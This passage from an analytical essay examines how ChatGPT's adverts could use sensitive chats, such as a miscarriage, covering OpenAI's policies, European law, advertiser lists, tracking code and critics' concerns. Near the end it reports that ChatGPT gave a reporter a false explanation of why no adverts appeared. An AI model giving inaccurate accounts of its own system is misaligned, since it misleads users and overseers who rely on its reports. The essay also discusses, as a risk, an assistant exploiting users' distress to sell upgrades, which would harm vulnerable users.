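The help page describes the information that can affect personalised adverts as "select signals from your broader ChatGPT experience". "Select" suggests that OpenAI leaves something out. It may well leave out every chat in which it refuses to show adverts, which would be easy because its software has already identified those chats. But OpenAI doesn't say so. It could make this clear by stating that it doesn't use those chats to choose adverts elsewhere.

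Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) makes the general point that training on people's prompts now matters less than whether those prompts shape the system's understanding of a person, and what else the company can do with that understanding.

She can protect herself by turning off personalised adverts, which stops OpenAI from using other chats, topics or her advert history to choose adverts. A separate switch turns off only the use of past chats and memory. On Monday, she could also have used a Temporary Chat, which shows no adverts and doesn't use or update memory. Each of these requires her to think about advertising before or soon after a miscarriage.

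Even with personalisation off, Monday's chat might indirectly affect Thursday's adverts. ChatGPT can use its memory to write Thursday's reply, and might suggest somewhere restful without many young families. OpenAI says it uses the current conversation to choose adverts. If that includes ChatGPT's replies, information from Monday could reach the advert system through Thursday's reply. The help page lists "personalized model responses" only for people with personalisation on, which implies that OpenAI doesn't otherwise use them to choose adverts. The page doesn't explain how the system would separate a personalised reply from the rest of the chat.

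### One sentence about sensitive data

The closest OpenAI comes to a rule on how it uses sensitive data is a sentence in its *US privacy policy* (version of 18 May 2026): "We don’t process sensitive data for the purpose of inferring characteristics about you." An ordinary reader might take this to mean that OpenAI won't infer that she has lost a pregnancy and use that inference to sell her a hotel room.

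The sentence has a more technical purpose. It appears among the disclosures for state privacy laws and closely follows an exemption in California's law. Californians can limit how a company uses their sensitive data, but the company doesn't have to offer that choice if it doesn't use the data to infer characteristics about them.

It also doesn't mention adverts or define sensitive data. If the woman had written "I miscarried", the advert system could match her with a retreat without inferring anything. If she hadn't, OpenAI could say that ChatGPT made the inference to answer her question, not to learn about her characteristics. ChatGPT could then save the inference as a memory, and OpenAI may use memories to select adverts.

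This is a real possibility, since Dash and colleagues' audit found health information in many users' ChatGPT memories. OpenAI would have to explain how it keeps those entries away from adverts, or why using them doesn't conflict with its policy.

On 30 April, OpenAI emailed American users about a new policy that let it use cookies to promote its own products on other websites. The policy lacked the assurance about sensitive data until OpenAI restored it and called the omission an error, according to *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded the assurance's return on 2 May. The quick correction suggests that OpenAI takes the assurance seriously, but the omission shows how easily a company can remove a protection that exists only in its own policy.

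Utah's law would give her a clearer rule because it covers anything a user types, but it applies only if ChatGPT counts as a mental health chatbot.

### Adverts from the current chat in Europe

OpenAI doesn't yet offer personalised adverts in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. It chooses adverts there from the current chat and a few details such as location, time of day and type of device, so a woman in Paris has more protection from adverts based on her earlier chats than a woman in Chicago.

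According to The Keyword, OpenAI relies on consent for personalised adverts in the UK, and people who refuse get adverts based on their current chat. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a notice in which OpenAI promises to ask users before personalised adverts begin.

OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy*, updated on 24 August 2026, relies on legitimate interests as the legal basis for "generic" adverts chosen from the current chat. That can be a valid basis for a chat about mattresses, but Article 9 doesn't allow it for health data. The policy's legal reasoning therefore holds only as long as OpenAI's filter keeps health conversations out of the advert system.

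The clause on passing references makes this harder. If a woman in Paris mentions last week's miscarriage while asking about hotels, her message contains health data. If OpenAI uses the whole message to choose an advert, it will be using health data without explicit consent, even if it followed its own placement policy. To avoid this, it would need to remove the reference before the message reached the advert system, or show no advert.

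Consent may not solve the problem for personalised adverts either. The policy mentions past chats when it describes these adverts, but not health. If OpenAI's consent screen uses the same general wording, users who agree to it won't have given explicit consent to the use of information about a pregnancy loss. OpenAI could avoid this problem by promising not to use such chats for personalised adverts.

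### Customer lists and tracking code

Advertisers can also supply their own information to ChatGPT. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts, Phone Number*, Cox (2026) describes a test in which the news site 404 Media bought two adverts. Both warned readers that ChatGPT isn't private and linked to an article about contractors who read users' chats. 404 Media used context hints to aim the adverts at people asking about privacy or current technology.

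It found that OpenAI also lets an advertiser upload email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising IDs, which OpenAI matches with ChatGPT accounts. The advertiser needs at least 25,000 matches to show adverts to the people on a list. With fewer, it can only exclude them. OpenAI told 404 Media that it usually deletes uploaded files within 24 hours. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ads Can Target Users by Email, Phone Number and Android ID* (2026) quotes more of the reply, in which OpenAI said advertisers can't see which individuals matched.

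The minimum would stop a small clinic from targeting its own patients, but a national fertility company could have 25,000 customers. OpenAI's *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published on 10 November, forbid such a company from uploading its customer list. Advertisers can't provide data that could reveal someone's past, present or future health, and the terms expressly include "Consumer Health Data" as Washington's law defines it. Advertisers also can't buy lists from data brokers or use the tools to infer sensitive information about anyone.

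These rules are stricter than a ban on lists with a disease in the name, but they depend on advertisers being honest about how they made their lists. OpenAI receives a column of email addresses, which looks the same whether the people bought prams or returned them. The rules also bind only advertisers, so they don't restrict the signals that OpenAI takes from its own users' chats.

Exclusion lists could help customers who don't want to see baby adverts. A pram company could upload the addresses of those who had opted out, even if there were only 50 of them. If the list recorded that they had miscarried, it would contain prohibited health data. It would probably be acceptable if customers had opted out without giving a reason, which is another advantage of not asking for one.

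OpenAI can also learn what users do on other websites. Many advertisers install its tracking code on their sites to find out whether adverts lead to sales. In *ChatGPT now knows what you do on other websites via ad collector*, Buchodi (2026) tested the code on a phone and found that it can link a visit to the person's ChatGPT account. Buchodi had observed 936 advertisers' versions of the code across 1,029 web addresses. If a pram shop used the code on its returns page, OpenAI might receive a clue about the woman's pregnancy loss that she hadn't typed into ChatGPT.

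The test shows that OpenAI can make the link, but not that it uses such visits to choose adverts. However, OpenAI's European policy lists information from advertisers among the sources for personalised adverts, so this use is possible where someone has consented.

The woman can also give information to an advertiser herself. OpenAI's terms provide for "Business Agents", which let users chat with an AI representative of a company. OpenAI says an advertiser sees only the messages people send it directly. If she tells a hotel's agent that she wants a room away from babies, the hotel will receive the same kind of clue as in the booking tests described earlier.

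### What an assistant without adverts could still do

In February 2026 Anthropic announced that its assistant, Claude, would have no adverts. This ruled out sponsored links beside conversations, advertiser influence on Claude's answers and product placements that users hadn't asked for. Anthropic earns its money mainly from subscriptions and business customers. It said it would be open about its reasons if it ever had to reconsider the policy.

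This decision rules out the clinic's advert on Monday and the spa advert on Thursday (uses 1 and 2). It also rules out recommending the counselling app (use 3) if the app's developer pays for the recommendation. Because there are no adverts to withhold, the woman doesn't have to rely on a filter to recognise her loss.

A promise not to carry adverts doesn't stop a company from selling her the assistant itself. Any company with a paid plan could offer an upgrade when a user seems to need more support, or plead with her to stay when she tries to cancel on a bad evening (uses 3 and 5). A company that depends on subscriptions has a strong reason to do this, though there is no sign that Anthropic times its offers in this way.

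The same is true of ChatGPT's paid plans, which have no adverts. OpenAI promises that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers, which covers a recommendation that an advertiser has paid for, but not necessarily one for OpenAI's own Plus plan. It also promises that it doesn't "optimize for time spent". That should discourage OpenAI from using her distress to keep her chatting, but it doesn't mention prices or cancellations.

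OpenAI promotes its paid plans to free users on other websites. To do this, it says it gives social networks and advertising companies identifiers such as cookie IDs and scrambled email addresses, but not conversations. What these identifiers reveal about users depends on how OpenAI chooses which users to include, as with BetterHelp's list of email addresses.

A promise that covered uses 3 and 5 would have to mention the company's own sales. For example, a company could say that it never uses what people tell the assistant about their health or feelings to decide when to offer an upgrade, what price to charge or how to respond to a cancellation. Such a promise would be useful from any company that makes an assistant, whether or not the assistant carries adverts.

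### The critics and the case for free access

Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February over the company's adverts and explained why in The New York Times. She was concerned that people tell ChatGPT about things like their medical fears and religious beliefs. AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were* quotes her argument that adverts could allow manipulation "in ways we don’t have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

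That concern remains even if no adverts appear beside health questions, because a company can still learn from those questions which offers a person finds hard to resist. OpenAI replies that it separates adverts from answers, keeps chats from advertisers and lets users control personalisation. These measures reduce the risk of manipulation by advertisers, but they do less to reduce the risk from OpenAI's own choice of adverts.

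The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights doubts that labelled advert boxes will satisfy advertisers for long, because ChatGPT's appeal is its personalised conversation. It wants regular independent audits and a strict separation between staff who improve adverts and staff who work on the model's behaviour. Audits would be more useful for Thursday's advert, because an auditor could check whether chats marked as sensitive ever reach the advert system.

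OpenAI mainly argues that adverts fund access for people who can't or won't pay. ChatGPT has about a billion monthly users and is expensive to run. A woman with little money who wants to know at night whether her bleeding is normal benefits from a good free assistant. If the alternative were a worse model or a monthly fee, many people would reasonably prefer adverts.

OpenAI also offers free users a version without adverts, though with fewer messages and without some tools, such as image creation. This is fairer than making bereaved women pay to avoid baby adverts, as Meta does with its British subscription. But a worried user who asks many questions is likely to reach the message limit.

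In March OpenAI reported that adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. It gave no figures, and a low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignored the adverts. These results are little evidence of how users in the woman's situation react, because there are too few of them to affect an average much.

Funding free access is a good reason to allow adverts, but a much weaker reason to use sensitive chats to choose them. A hotel will still pay for an advert in Thursday's chat if OpenAI ignores a sensitive chat from Monday. Personalisation presumably makes adverts more profitable, but OpenAI has started its European advertising business without it. Excluding only the chats that are already too sensitive to carry adverts should cost OpenAI far less than giving up personalisation altogether.

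### Which of the five uses the companies' promises cover

Meta's promise covers both adverts (uses 1 and 2) if Meta recognises the whole conversation as about health, but it may not recognise the part about the pram. OpenAI's placement rule covers Monday's advert, but none of its published rules clearly covers Thursday's unless the woman turns personalisation off or lives where OpenAI doesn't offer it. OpenAI also promises not to give chats to advertisers (use 4) or let adverts influence answers (part of use 3). Neither company's promises on adverts cover prices or offers timed to her mood (use 5).

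Anyone with a free American account can test Monday's rule by typing her questions. Testing Thursday's advert would require the paired accounts described earlier. Asking ChatGPT for an explanation won't help, because by default it has no access to the adverts. When an AdExchanger reporter asked why none had appeared, ChatGPT replied that only mobile users were getting them, which OpenAI said was untrue.
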